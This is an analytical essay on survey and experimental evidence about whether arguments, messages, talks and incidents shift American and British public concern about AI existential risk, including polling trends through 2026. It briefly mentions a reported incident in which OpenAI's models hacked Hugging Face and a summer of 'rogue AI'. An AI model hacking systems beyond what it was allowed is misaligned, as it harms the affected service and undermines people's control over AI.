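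This is stronger evidence than the before-and-after surveys do provide that a short article can change policy views, at least for a few minutes. Menon and Zhang found no such change, perhaps because their texts described a threat to jobs without suggesting that any policy would help. Johanna thinks the hopeful article did better partly because it convinced readers that regulation would work. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and because she used only one article per tone, any other difference between the articles could explain the results.

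### Arguments that hardly move people

A 2024 poll by Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, found much smaller effects. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll as "small and scrappy". Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

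If rises and falls were equally likely, a split as uneven as 100 to 75 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The Dutch group scores its probability question by counting any rise as an effect and leaving out falls. That method would turn the same result into "20% more aware."

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, about a possible threat to humanity, but then argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates, ahead of two real arguments. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to select the same number twice.

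The argument from expert opinion, which told people that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, did worst. A commenter suggested that the experts' figure may have sounded reassuring, because participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Advocates who quote surveys of researchers on when machines will reach human-level intelligence may have the same problem, since Americans have tended to give earlier dates than researchers do.

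An earlier round listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. After AI Impacts dropped the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A campaign that tests its message without counterarguments may therefore measure an effect that disappears once people hear objections.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Some advocates have concluded they should talk about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, and for two other organisations. They argue openly for public pressure to regulate AI.

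An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Fifteen times, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw every message three or four times. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest, below weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

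The method forces people to choose, which avoids the common problem of respondents rating everything as important. But it measures only relative appeal. In the usual model of such choices, the probability of picking message *i* as the best is

*e*^(*uᵢ*) / Σ *e*^(*uⱼ*),

where *u* is a message's appeal and the sum covers the four messages on the screen. Adding the same amount to every *u* leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The ranking would therefore be the same whether all 18 messages sent people to their phones or none did. When Trippenbach and colleagues write that messages about existential risk "fail to mobilize" the public, they go beyond what the test can show.

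Nobody signed a petition in the test. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that won the comparison might produce little political action. Each theme also had three messages, so a single bad one could lower a theme's result, as happened with mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several reasons why messages about extinction perform badly. People avoid reminders of death, have no personal experience to relate the danger to, and underestimate exponential growth. They think the last of these makes the *AI 2027* scenario feel unrealistic to the public. This is plausible, but their test didn't compare fast scenarios with slow ones.

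Polls from October 2026 partly support the ranking. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans see a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, while 65% see a high risk of many jobs disappearing and 73% see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. But the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll in which about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Advocates may do better by describing existential risk as losing control of AI, which is much of what they mean by it, than by talking about everyone dying.

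### An evening at Harvard

The 2026 study of a public event involved a far longer message and a friendlier audience. On 11 March about 180 people came to Harvard University to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after. Soares therefore helped assess the effect of his own talk.

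Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Because the answers came in wide bands, a small shift in opinion could move the median by 20 points. Using the middle of each band, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

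People who knew less about the subject were more likely to change their estimates. Among 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it, which is too few to mean much. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, though, and an hour with a specialist may have changed how much people thought they had known.

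The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. Afterwards 96% agreed. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if people who disliked the talk were less likely to complete the second, the reported average rise is too large. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates, even anonymously.

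The result differs from AI Impacts' in that estimates rose overall even though Kestin raised counterarguments during the conversation. One was that systems trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Estimates may still have risen because Soares could answer him. A commenter had suggested that AI Impacts similarly print a reply after each counterargument.

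### The rise since 2022

None of these studies can show whether the country as a whole has become more aware. To track this, the Existential Risk Observatory periodically puts its open question to about 300 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The last column lists events that preceded each round, but they have not been shown to have caused any change in awareness.

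| Round | Named AI | Yearly pace since the previous round | Events since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | (ChatGPT had just come out) |
| April 2023 | 12% | 15 points | Spread of ChatGPT, letter calling for a pause |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 points | Statement on extinction by AI leaders and researchers |
| December 2025 | 24% | 5 points | *AI 2027* and the film about it, Soares's book |
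| Summer 2026 | 34% | about 15 points | Shumer's essay, OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face |

The group published the 34% by 19 August 2026, so the warnings of that September can't have contributed to it. With 300 people in each round, the rise from 24% to 34% has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.07.

The rise is probably real, but its true size could be from about 3 to 17 points. The apparent acceleration is less certain, because a rise of 3 points in eight months would be no faster than in the previous period. The group's author is similarly cautious about the pace. The rise from 12% to 15% could be due to chance alone.

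The level is much less reliable than the trend, as the author also says. A reader noted that 74% of Prolific's American participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and the group did not reweight its early samples to correct for this. The British figures are clearer evidence that the level is unreliable. PauseAI lists 19% for Britain from the group's research, apparently in 2024, while Rethink Priorities got 9% that summer from a sample almost five times as large as the group's usual one, weighted to match the population. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. If Prolific's members have also seen more surveys about AI in recent years, they may think of the idea more readily than other people do, which would exaggerate the trend too.

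Independent evidence supports at least the early part of the rise. YouGov found that the share of Britons picking AI as a top threat to human survival grew from 7% in February 2022 to 17% about 15 months later, while no other threat on the list gained. In November 2025, however, Trippenbach and colleagues found no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing. The Dutch group measured 24% a month later. Both findings could be right, because in polls with direct questions about losing control of AI, about 60% had for years said they were concerned, and the same people may have begun to think of it without a prompt.

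### Campaigns, products or incidents

The Existential Risk Observatory's author guesses that the latest rise in awareness came from faster progress in AI and a summer of "rogue AI," along with the media attention they received, and does not credit outreach. The group had also attributed the rise in early 2023 to coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of participants in each survey had heard of by that April.

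The timing of changes in public awareness fits the spread of ChatGPT better than it fits campaigns. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it the most successful effort of its kind at winning attention. Yet in the year between the survey rounds before and after the statement, the share of Americans naming AI rose by only three points, and searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. An effect could have come and gone between the rounds. The faster rise before April 2023 coincided with both the spread of ChatGPT and the letter calling for a pause, so its timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

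A rough calculation shows how little of the rise people could owe directly to watching a film. Suppose that each of the 8.9 million views of the *AI 2027* film was by a different American adult, that 40% of those people began naming AI as a result, and that half of them still did so when the Dutch group asked. All three assumptions are generous. The film would then account for

8.9 million × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 1.8 million people,

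or 0.7% of roughly 265 million American adults. The rise from 15% to 24% corresponds to about 24 million. This doesn't rule out a larger indirect effect, since journalists and politicians watch films too, and a reporter who already knows the argument may cover an incident differently. But advocates can't claim the whole rise on the strength of their audience figures.

The incidents of summer 2026 came late in the eight months between rounds, and the group had its result within about a month of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Some or all of the ten-point rise may have happened before then. Opinion on policy seems to have been moving already. *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (600 WREC, 2026), a brief report on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, describes growing agreement on stricter rules, including among Republicans who had been more sceptical. In a May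 poll by CBS News (2026), two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI.

Most of the September polls asked their questions for the first time, so they are little help in explaining what caused people's views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it. Public First polled six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Between 45% and 51% in each country wanted a pause in developing more powerful AI, and between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI wiping out humanity. The similar results in the United States, Canada and four European countries suggest that people were responding to international news more than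 to any national campaign. These results could also reflect views people had held for months.

Reuters and Ipsos asked one question both before and after the September warnings. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, chance could produce a difference of nearly four points. Although 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, a month of warnings on television moved this answer by three points at most, or perhaps a little more if opinion would otherwise have improved. However, the question was about AI's effect on society now, so a viewer could have become afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

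Asking the open question every month would do more to separate these causes, because it would show any jump in the weeks after an incident or a campaign. The group could also ask respondents where they had heard about the risk. Their memory of this is unreliable, but even rough answers would show whether they mention the campaigns at all.
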